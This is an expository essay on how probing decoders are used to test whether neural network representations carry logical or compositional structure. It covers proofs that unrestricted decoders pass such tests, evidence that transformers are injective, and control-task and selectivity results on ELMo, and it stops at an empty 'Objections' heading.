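# Decoder expressivity and tests of what neural network representations contain

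## What an adequacy test checks, and what the decoder contributes

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they track which statements are true or how the words of a phrase fit together. Researchers therefore train a second, usually much smaller function, called a *decoder* or *probe*, to predict such properties or structures from the list. An *adequacy test* uses a decoder to judge whether representations carry a stated logical or compositional structure.

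The outcome depends on the decoder as well as on the representations. A decoder that is too simple may miss structure that is present, while a very flexible one may build the structure itself, which is then wrongly credited to the network. A good score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the result comes from the representation or from the decoder's own capacity to fit the target, which *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls the attribution problem.

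Machine learning researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a "representation". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for something that stands for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. Researchers use an adequacy test to look for evidence that a pattern of activity is a representation in this stricter sense.

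### Decoders and held-out data

The crudest decoder is a lookup table, a list of vectors with an answer beside each. It can pair any vector on the list with any answer whatever, and it has nothing to offer for a vector that is missing from the list. A linear decoder computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the representation, $W$ and $b$ hold numbers that training adjusts, and $g$ converts raw scores into a prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give this as the form of a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it amounts to a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more nonlinear layers between $h$ and the prediction, so the boundary can bend. Four points are enough to show the difference. Take the corners of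 a square, 00, 01, 10 and 11: no straight line separates the corners with equal digits from the corners with unequal ones, while an MLP with two hidden units separates them easily.

The *expressivity* of a class of decoders is the range of functions it can compute. A large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily well, so it is nearly as permissive as a lookup table.

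To fit a decoder, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the representations, and adjusts the decoder until its errors on the labels are small, leaving the network unchanged. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that the probe receives only the hidden state, not the prompt, and compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. The researcher then scores the decoder on examples kept out of the fitting. In one experiment in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the other 30%. Held-out examples expose a decoder that has only memorised its training data, since a lookup table has no entries for new inputs. No examples can be held out, however, when the inputs form a small closed set and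 the test covers all of them.

### The logical and the compositional criterion

If $E(s)$ is the representation of a sentence $s$ and $D$ is the decoder, then $D(E(s))$ is the decoded meaning of $s$. Adequacy tests check these decoded meanings against two kinds of standard.

The logical criterion concerns how the meanings of different sentences relate. Logically equivalent sentences must decode to the same meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence must flip its decoded truth value. If $s$ entails $t$, a decoder that returns "true" for $s$ must also return "true" for $t$. A list of active concepts cannot replace this criterion. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans".

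Bao and colleagues applied the negation clause to Meta's Llama models. For each of six topics, among them cities, inventors and the symbols of chemical elements, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, whose labels flip. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they counted any higher score as success. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also generalized to statements joined with "and" or "or", with clearly better scores for "and" than for "or" on three of the topics.

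Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The comparison between models is some evidence for this, because the same kinds of probe failed on the weakest model, so the probes' capacity alone cannot explain the successes. But a probe could succeed by ranking statements only a little better than chance, while the criterion requires every negation to flip the decoded value.

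The compositional criterion concerns how the meaning of a whole depends on its parts. Its source is the principle of compositionality in the philosophy of language, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives as follows: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. For a test this becomes an equation. Let $f$ be an operation that builds a longer expression out of shorter ones, such as joining two sentences with "and", and let $f^{M}$ be the matching operation on meanings. The criterion is

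$$D(E(f(s_1,\dots,s_n))) = f^{M}\big(D(E(s_1)),\dots,D(E(s_n))\big).$$

The left side passes the whole expression through the network and the decoder. The right side passes each part through separately, then combines the results using the operation on meanings. A map that satisfies this equation for every operation and every choice of parts is a *homomorphism*.

The meanings and the operations have to be fixed before the test begins, because a compositionality equation constrains nothing if the tester can adjust its terms afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1994 result of Zadrozny that for any assignment $m$ of meanings to strings, there is another assignment $\mu$ with $\mu(s.t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t))$, where $s.t$ is $s$ followed by $t$, and the old meanings can be recovered as $\mu(s)(s) = m(s)$. The new assignment is compositional by construction. Janssen proved something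 similar in 1983 for the case in which the theorist may replace the grammar's operations. The encyclopedia replies to Zadrozny that a person could learn every value of $\mu$ without knowing what any expression means.

### Sixteen random vectors

A small example makes it possible to check every case. Two sentences, p and q, can be true or false in four combinations, and a truth function of p and q fixes an answer, 1 or 0, for each combination. Four answers with two options each give 16 functions. Each has a four-bit truth table, as these six show:

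| Function | p true, q true | p true, q false | p false, q true | p false, q false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p and q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p or q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| if p then q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each of the 16 functions is given a vector of 64 numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, regardless of its truth table. The truth tables of p and "not p" are opposites, 1100 and 0011, but the two functions' vectors are no more related than any other pair. Any two of the vectors are roughly 11 units apart.

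The decoder $D$ takes one of these vectors and returns four bits. Under the criteria, the bits for "not f" must be the bits for f with every 0 and 1 swapped, which gives 16 equations. The bits for "f and g" must have a 1 exactly where f and g both do, which gives 256. f entails g when g has a 1 wherever f does. This holds for 81 of the 256 ordered pairs, and the decoded tables must preserve all of them. Equivalence is automatic here because equivalent formulas, such as "not (p and q)" and "not p or not q", express the same truth function and so share a vector. A real network would usually produce two different vectors for these formulas, and the decoder would have to map both to the same four bits.

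A decoder can satisfy all of these equations and still be wrong. Suppose it returns the correct table with the two middle bits swapped. The swap exchanges p and q throughout, so every equation still holds, but the decoder gets eight of the 16 functions wrong, including p and q themselves. The test must therefore also require the right tables for p and q. The equations for "not" and "and" then fix the rest, since these two operations generate all 16 functions from p and q. Herrmann and Levinstein guard against the same sort of case in their conditions for a belief-like representation, which require accuracy as well as coherence, uniformity and use by the model.

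Nobody put any logic into the 16 vectors, but they all differ, so one can tell from any vector which function it belongs to. A lookup table with 16 rows therefore provably passes the whole test. Whether this shows that the vectors represent propositional logic depends on whether one thinks the logic is in the vectors or in the decoder.

### Crediting the system or the instrument

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, have a bookkeeping rule for exactly this. Their subject is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a token such as *cat* can be about cats, and they describe any system under audit as a chain:

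$$\Sigma \xrightarrow{\;\Phi\;} \mathcal{R} \xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{A}\;} \mathcal{M}.$$

$\Sigma$ contains the symbols, $\mathcal{R}$ the internal representations and $\mathcal{M}$ the meanings. The encoder $\Phi$ ($E$ in the notation above) maps symbols to representations, and the readout $\mathcal{A}$ ($D$ above) maps representations to meanings. The auditor declares a target interpretation and compares the resulting meanings with it.

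Under the rule, a readout $\mathcal{A}$ belongs to the system if it operates inside the system, as does the output layer that drives an agent's movements. If the auditor supplies the readout, it is part of the instrument, like the scale on a thermometer. The auditor can then credit the system only with the encoder, and any accuracy measured through the readout is conditional on that readout. Quigley and Maynard call this "instrument-dependent agreement". It does not establish whether the system implements a corresponding interpretation, and evidence for that has to come from the system's own mechanisms. In the example of the 16 vectors, $\Phi$ is a random assignment and all the logic is in the table, which a researcher wrote, so the system can be credited only with the random assignment.

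Their worked example tests a system using the system's own readout. They trained an agent to move on a 10-by-10 plane in response to commands made of a colour, which names a landmark, and a direction, which adds one unit of displacement. The composition rule is vector addition. The agent trained on six of the eight possible commands, and a command counted as understood if the agent's interpretation fell within 0.5 of the target. For the withheld command RED WEST, the sum of the agent's separate interpretations of RED and WEST was 0.115 from the target, but its interpretation of the two words together was 0.580 from the target and 0.670 from that sum. The homomorphism equation therefore failed even though the parts were right. A second version, which learned from coordinate errors, shows that an agent can interpret a whole command correctly without composing it from the parts. Its interpretations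 of both withheld commands fell within the tolerance but differed from the sums of the parts by 0.458 and 0.334, compared with at most 0.057 for the trained commands.

Two withheld commands in a toy world illustrate the method but establish very little about networks in general. The rule is also limited, because it determines whether a readout belongs to the network or the researcher, but not how much the readout contributes to a result. Quigley and Maynard classify both a linear readout and a 16-row lookup table as instrument, although the two contribute very different amounts. Nearly every probing study uses a decoder that the researcher trained, so nearly every probing result counts as instrument-dependent under this rule.

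### Present, used, or easy to extract

A claim that a network "represents" some structure can mean that the information is present in its activations, that the network uses it, or that it is easy to extract. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Presence has an exact measure, mutual information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

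where the entropy $H(X)$ is the average surprise in learning the value of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the surprise that remains once $Y$ is known. If someone picks one of the 16 truth functions at random, its entropy is 4 bits. The vector identifies the function, so no surprise remains, and the mutual information is the full 4 bits. The same holds for any *injective encoding*, one that gives different inputs different representations: it keeps all the information in the input. No decoder appears in the formula. Presence is therefore a cheap finding. A street map of Toronto, in Yetman's example, also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, and it does not represent the ink.

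Yetman's other conditions concern use. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour towards the feature, and the internal state must play a causal part in that behaviour. No probe can establish this, however simple. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the gap between available and causally used information as well established, and Barez and colleagues point out that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Only an intervention, in which researchers alter the activations and record the effect on the output, directly tests whether the network uses the information.

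Ease of extraction depends directly on the decoder's expressivity, because "easy" has no meaning until we specify which decoders are allowed. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is computable from a representation from one that is encoded in it, and a powerful probe can show only that the property is computable. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) removed the signal of chemical composition from a network's representations of molecules. Gradient-boosted trees, which are flexible decoders that add up many small decision trees, still predicted purely compositional targets well by reconstructing what had been removed. Presumably some trace of composition had survived, but the trees' score is not evidence that composition was still easy to extract.

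Researchers disagree about which decoder to choose, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes two camps. One wants the simplest probe, so that any success can be attributed to the representation. The other wants the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information. Stating the question explicitly resolves much of this dispute, since the first camp is measuring how easily information can be extracted and the second is estimating whether it is present. Some disagreement remains. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that recovering syntax already takes a quadratic geometry, so a strictly linear rule would exclude structure that many people would want to count, while an arbitrary universal approximator can produce a positive result through its own expressivity. Selectivity, a decoder's accuracy on the real labels minus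 its accuracy on random ones, is one attempt to find a level of expressivity between these extremes.

The 16 vectors contain all 4 bits of information, and there is no network that could use it, so the only open question is whether propositional logic is easy to read from them. That depends on which functions $D$ is allowed to be.

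## Proofs that an unrestricted decoder passes almost any test

The lookup table for the 16 random vectors is one case of a general result. If $D$ can be any function, every encoding that gives different inputs different representations has a decoder that passes the test.

### Inverting the encoding

Let $t(s)$ be the answer that the test wants for input $s$. If the encoding $E$ is injective, it has an inverse $E^{-1}$ that takes each vector back to its input. Let the decoder recover the input and then label it:

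$$D = t \circ E^{-1}, \qquad D(E(s)) = t(E^{-1}(E(s))) = t(s).$$

This decoder is right on every input. On vectors that $E$ never produces, it can return anything.

The proof uses no property of $t$, so it also works for labels chosen by tossing a coin. There are $16^{16}$ ways to assign a four-bit table to each of the 16 vectors, about 18 quintillion, and for each assignment there is a decoder that recovers it perfectly. The correct assignment is one of these, but nothing about the vectors distinguishes it from the others. Sixteen random vectors in 64 dimensions are linearly independent with probability one, so even a linear decoder can produce any of these assignments.

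Injectivity is a slightly stronger condition than the proof needs. A correct decoder exists exactly when $E$ never gives the same vector to two inputs with different labels. If two such inputs shared a vector, $D$ would have to return two labels for it. Otherwise, $D$ can map each vector to the one label shared by all inputs that produce it.

### The same result in bits

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, state the result in terms of mutual information. Let $S$ be a random sentence and $T$ a label that depends on it, such as the part of speech of one of its words. Their proof rests on the data-processing inequality, according to which no computation on a variable can add information about $T$. Applied twice, it gives

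$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;E(S)) \;\ge\; I(T;E^{-1}(E(S))) \;=\; I(T;S).$$

The first step holds because the network computes the representation from the sentence, and the second because $E^{-1}$ computes the sentence from the representation. The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them.

Pimentel and colleagues use the example of BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. If BERT is injective, its vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A text file of the sentence also contains the same information. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations. Suppose one perfect probe reads BERT's vectors and another reads only the word, $W$, without its context. The gap between them is $I(T;S \mid W)$, the information about syntax that the rest of the sentence adds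 to the word, and it doesn't depend on BERT.

They assume injectivity without proving it. They argue that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector. A footnote adds that even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would never coincide. This supports the assumption but also shows how weak it is, since the 16 random vectors satisfy it as well as BERT does.

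### Putting logic onto arbitrary vectors

One might hope that structure is harder to fake than labels, because "and" and "not" tie the answers for different vectors together. It is no harder. Let $D$ take each of the 16 vectors to its truth table and let $E$ take each table back to its vector. Now define operations on the vectors themselves:

$$v \sqcap w = E(D(v) \wedge D(w)), \qquad {\sim}v = E(\neg D(v)).$$

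To compute $v \sqcap w$, we decode both vectors, take the "and" bit by bit, and re-encode the result. For example, the vectors for p and q decode to 1100 and 1010, whose "and" is 1000, so the result is the vector for "p and q". Because $D$ undoes $E$, $D(v \sqcap w) = D(v) \wedge D(w)$ and $D({\sim}v) = \neg D(v)$, so the decoder is a homomorphism.

Every law of propositional logic now holds among the vectors. Take the law that "not (v and w)" equals "not v or not w", and define $\sqcup$ from "or" in the same way:

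1. The left side, ${\sim}(v \sqcap w)$, decodes to $\neg(D(v) \wedge D(w))$.
2. The right side, ${\sim}v \sqcup {\sim}w$, decodes to $\neg D(v) \vee \neg D(w)$.
3. These are the same truth table, because truth tables obey the law.
4. $D$ gives different vectors different tables, so the two sides are the same vector.

The same argument works for any other law, and entailment carries over from the truth tables to the vectors in the same way.

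The choice of which vector goes with which truth table is arbitrary. A different assignment usually gives a different "and" that obeys all the same laws. There are $16!$ assignments, but permuting the four columns of the truth tables, which can be done in 24 ways, leaves the operation on vectors unchanged. The number of distinct "and" operations is therefore $16!/24$, or about 872 billion. The same method also works for arithmetic. If the vectors are numbered from 0 to 15, we can define the sum of two vectors by adding their numbers and wrapping round at 16, as on a sixteen-hour clock.

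A many-to-one decoder deals with equivalent sentences that have different vectors, as they usually do in a real network. Let $m(s)$ be the truth table of sentence $s$, and let $D = m \circ E^{-1}$. For "not (p and q)" and "not p or not q", $D$ recovers two different sentences and returns 0111 for both. It also satisfies the compositional criterion:

$$D(E(s \text{ and } t)) = m(s \text{ and } t) = m(s) \wedge m(t) = D(E(s)) \wedge D(E(t)).$$

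The outer steps repeat the inversion proof, and the middle step follows from the truth table for "and". The encoding only has to give each sentence a distinct vector, because $m$ does all the parsing and logic. An encoding that listed the sentences alphabetically and used each sentence's position as a one-number vector would also pass.

Many vectors now decode to 1000, so operations on the vectors have to pick one representative for each table when re-encoding. Then $v \sqcap v$ may be a different vector from $v$, although both decode to the same table, so the laws hold only for the decoded meanings. Farquhar and colleagues prove a related theorem about decoders trained without labels to give consistent answers for a statement and its negation.

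### Do transformers keep their inputs apart?

These proofs would matter little if real networks mapped many different inputs to the same representation. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has steps that can merge different vectors. Its standard normalization step, for example, subtracts the mean from a vector, so two vectors that differ by the same amount in every entry come out identical. For reasons like this, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) holds that language models are not invertible in the strict sense but are invertible in an "input-restricted" one.

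The restriction matters because a network has to keep apart only the vectors that actual prompts produce, and these are sparsely scattered points. Projecting a plane onto a line merges infinitely many points, but 16 points drawn at random from the plane will almost surely land in 16 different places on it.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report a proof that transformers with random initial weights are injective with probability one. They needed this for a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. Their result concerns all of a layer's activations together, one vector for each position in the prompt. They only conjecture that the vector at the last position is enough by itself, and they do not address trained weights.

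Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove both of these for models that read text from left to right, as GPT-2 and Llama do. Fix two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $r(s;\theta)$ for the vector at the last position, and let

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The prompts collide exactly when $h(\theta) = 0$. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a draw from a continuous distribution lands in with probability zero.

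One choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, switching off the rest of the network leaves a final vector that is just the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can carry the first mismatched token to the last position. The usual ways of initializing a network draw parameters from continuous distributions, so the two prompts produce the same final vector with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so the probability that any pair produces the same vector is also zero.

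No finite number of gradient descent steps can carry a region of parameter space with positive volume into the collision set. A step with step size $\eta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the map $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. This map is also real-analytic, and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume, is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step can bend a region but cannot flatten it to zero volume.

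The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and step sizes between 0 and 1. It does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, and an engineer can still force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers have finite precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at one position has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, which allows $2^{65{,}536}$ different vectors. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than vectors once prompts reach roughly 3,900 tokens, so some prompts of that length must collide. Adequacy tests mostly use short sentences, for which this counting argument does not guarantee collisions.

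For ordinary prompts, the experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared their last-position vectors in about 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were within $10^{-6}$ of each other, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together and extended each by every token in the vocabulary. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They also found none when they stored the weights of several models at 4 or 8 bits.

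They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that computes $E^{-1}$ in practice for at least some real networks. It uses the vectors at every position of one layer. To find the first token, it runs candidate tokens through the network until one reproduces the first vector. It then keeps that token, tries candidates for the second position, and so on to the end of the prompt. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took about 3,890 seconds.

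### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

Philosophers met this problem long before anyone probed neural networks. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. We can know that some relation with a certain pattern holds among its events, but not what that relation is. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman objected that this leaves us knowing almost nothing. He says that two systems have the same structure when their members can be paired one-to-one so that their relations match. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a set of dots, one for each person, with lines joining the dots of people who know each other. But Russell's definition allows any set of pairs to count as a relation, so any collection with the right number of things can have any given structure.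 If we know only that *some* relation gives the world structure W, we know only how many things the world contains.

Newman considers the reply that only "real" relations count, not "fictitious" ones defined by listing pairs. Take four objects named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a list that pairs *a* with each of the other three. The same pairs also stand in the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets". This relation counts as real because it is not defined by a list, though nobody would think we learn anything about the objects from it. Russell's defender must then say that the relation has to be "important", but Newman sees no way to judge the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect.

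The operation $\sqcap$ is a relation of the alphabet kind because its definition, though not a list, depends entirely on names that a researcher assigned. Newman concluded that a claim about structure has content only when it concerns a definite relation, given beforehand. For a network, that relation could be vector addition or the computation that the next layer performs. Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 is usually read as a concession, but Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from its text.

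Hilary Putnam made a similar claim about computation in 1988. He argued that every open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, one can pair its state at each moment with whatever state the automaton should be in at that moment. Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a pairing covers only what actually happened. He argued that to implement an automaton, a system must also be one that *would* have made the right transitions from other states and under other inputs.

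The 16 vectors do not meet this demand, because no process turns the vectors for p and q into the vector for "p and q". A network does move from one state to another, and a researcher can change its state and see what it does next, but a decoder fitted to stored activations leaves out these transitions.

### Merged inputs, limited data and unseen sentences

An encoding that gives different inputs the same vector can fail a test however powerful the decoder is. For example, if an encoding adds up a vector for each word and ignores word order, "if p then q" and "if q then p" get the same vector. Their truth tables are 1011 and 1101, so no decoder can return the right table for both. Suppose another encoding merges only these two of the 16 truth functions of p and q. If all 16 are equally likely, the encoding keeps 3.875 of the 4 bits that identify the function, and the best possible decoder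 gets 15 of the 16 right.

Failure is harder to interpret when the decoder has been trained. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a transformer, the information is not missing. This conclusion holds for the vector at the end of the prompt, within the limits of their theorem. But the vector at an earlier position depends only on the words up to that point, so it is the same for two sentences with the same opening, and a probe there can fail because the word that determines the answer comes later.

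The proofs also don't show that training will find the decoder. Pimentel and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared how well part-of-speech tags in eleven languages could be predicted from BERT and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In principle BERT cannot do worse, because a decoder could identify the word from BERT's vector, look up its fastText vector, and predict the tag from that. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one that did best on validation data. In six of the eleven languages, the MLP trained on fastText still did better. For Turkish, it left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag, compared with 0.36 bits for BERT. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the word-identifying step from a finite training set, which for Turkish had 37,769 words.

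With random vectors, more training would not help. Three sentences have 256 truth functions, each with an eight-bit table. A decoder trained on random vectors assigned to half of these functions will get about half of the bits right on the rest, whatever the learning method, because the new vectors have no connection to their tables. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their existence proof a form of extreme overfitting. In one of their experiments with language models, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names.

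However, a decoder that does the logic itself can also handle unseen sentences. For example, a decoder could use SIPIT to recover the input text from a network's activations, then pass that text to a program that computes truth tables. This combination handles formulas nobody has tried before and needs no labelled examples, but few people would credit the network with the logic. A flexible decoder trained on enough labelled sentences could end up doing something similar, and you could not tell this from its held-out accuracy alone.

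## Experiments with random labels: control tasks and selectivity

Researchers can find out how much of a score comes from the decoder by giving it a task that the network cannot have learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) does this with randomly assigned labels. If a decoder scores almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

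Their main worry was that a probe could rely on word identity. In a blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), Hewitt imagines a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network that turns every word into either M or N. If words of class R and class S get the same symbol, the network does not distinguish them. But real representations are long vectors that usually also reveal which word they stand for. A probe can then memorise which words are R and which are S, and score highly even though the network never made the distinction.

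### Random tags and random heads

The first real task is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun, verb or adjective. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign one tag to each word in the vocabulary, drawing tags in proportion to their real frequencies so that common tags stay common. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, whatever its role there. For example, if "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the corpus is labelled as an adverb.

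A network cannot have learned these random tags from ordinary text, but a probe can learn them. It has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the word's tag, which stays the same when the word appears in new sentences. If each occurrence of a word got its own random tag, memorising tags would not help with new sentences, and every probe would score at chance on held-out text.

The second task is to predict the edges of a dependency tree, which link each word to its head, the word it grammatically depends on. In "the dog barked", the head of "the" is "dog" and the head of "dog" is "barked". The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules, with equal probability: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. It uses rules because sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not work as a label.

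Even a probe that memorizes every training label scores below 100% on a control task, because some held-out words never occur in the training text and it can only guess their labels. If a fraction $k$ of the held-out words occurred in training, and a guess is right with probability $g$, the accuracy ceiling is $k + (1-k)g$. With $k = 0.95$ and $g = 0.1$, it is 95.5%. The real task has no such ceiling, because the context of an unfamiliar word often reveals its part of speech.

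*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. It is zero for the 16 random vectors in the earlier example, because a lookup table or linear decoder can reproduce random truth tables as easily as the real ones.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that process the sentence in both directions. They used vectors from the first layer and 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text with hand-checked tags and trees. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each word $j$ as a possible head of word $i$ by computing $h_j^{\top} A h_i$ with a learned matrix $A$, and picks the word with the highest score.

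The table gives their results, in percent, for the default settings. The last two columns give the same probes' selectivity with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe's input and hidden units during training, and with settings the two researchers picked by hand to make the probes selective.

| Task and probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | With dropout | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
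| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Tags, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Tags, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Edges, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's prose gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

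On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe and the one-layer MLP differ by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task. The real-task scores alone give no reason to prefer either probe. The MLP could evidently have scored in the nineties by memorising a tag for each word, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo's representations group words by part of speech. This objection applies less to the linear probe, though it too learned enough random tags to tag 71.2% of held-out words correctly.

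The edge results are harder to interpret. A selectivity of −0.7 means that the MLP was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one. This can happen because the control task requires only the identity of a word and the location of the two ends of the sentence, while the real task depends on how the words relate. MLPs were also the most accurate edge probes, even after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo holds some information about syntactic trees that a bilinear function cannot extract, and they accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for this reason.

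They also trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs on the real tags and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases. But in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLPs often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, which the corpus tags as singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. The proposed explanation is that the MLP picks up "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" as separate signals and combines them itself. If so, the MLP partly constructs the category it outputs. This hypothesis came from reading through the errors and was not tested.

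### Making a probe more selective

Shrinking the probe was the most effective change. Cutting the hidden layer of the tagging MLP from 1,000 units to 10 left its accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged, at 97.2%, but lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%. Restricting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, which also limits it to passing ten numbers, lowered its control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points.

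Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked best for edges. It raised the selectivity of the one-layer MLP from −0.7 to 6.2, but real accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Training on only about 4,000 or 400 sentences also made the tagging probes more selective, presumably because a few examples are enough to learn a general rule but not an arbitrary tag for every word. On edges, the smaller training sets lowered the probes' real accuracy too much.

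Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, slightly lowered the selectivity of both tagging MLPs. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging but helped the MLPs on edge prediction. Both methods are standard ways to narrow the gap between a model's scores on training data and on new data, but a probe that has memorised a tag for every word has almost no such gap, because the tags are equally correct in new sentences.

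Dropout made the linear and bilinear probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang write that their hand-picked settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases, but for the bilinear probe their table lists a selectivity of 7.9 with the hand-picked setting and 16.7 with dropout. No single method works best for every probe, and Hewitt and Liang say that selective MLPs are hard to find.

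### A reversed ranking of layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small difference with a linear probe, 97.2% against 96.6%. But on the control task, the probe scored 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The second layer therefore has higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. The one-layer MLP shows the same reversal, with a selectivity of 8.8 on the second layer and 4.5 on the first.

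The first layer is closer to the input, so its vectors may make the word easier to identify, and a word's identity largely determines its part of speech. The probe's extra 0.6 points on the first layer could come from this shortcut rather than from a better representation of parts of speech. They use the same argument to explain why the second layer may encode parts of speech even though an untrained network gives about the same tagging accuracy.

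The pattern is weaker for edges than the paper claims. It describes the second layer as more selective for every probe, but the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

The second layer's higher selectivity does not show that it represents parts of speech better, because a layer can become more selective just by blurring the differences between individual words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* states that the result is consistent with the word-identity explanation but does not confirm it, and "merely reopens the question".

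### Objections

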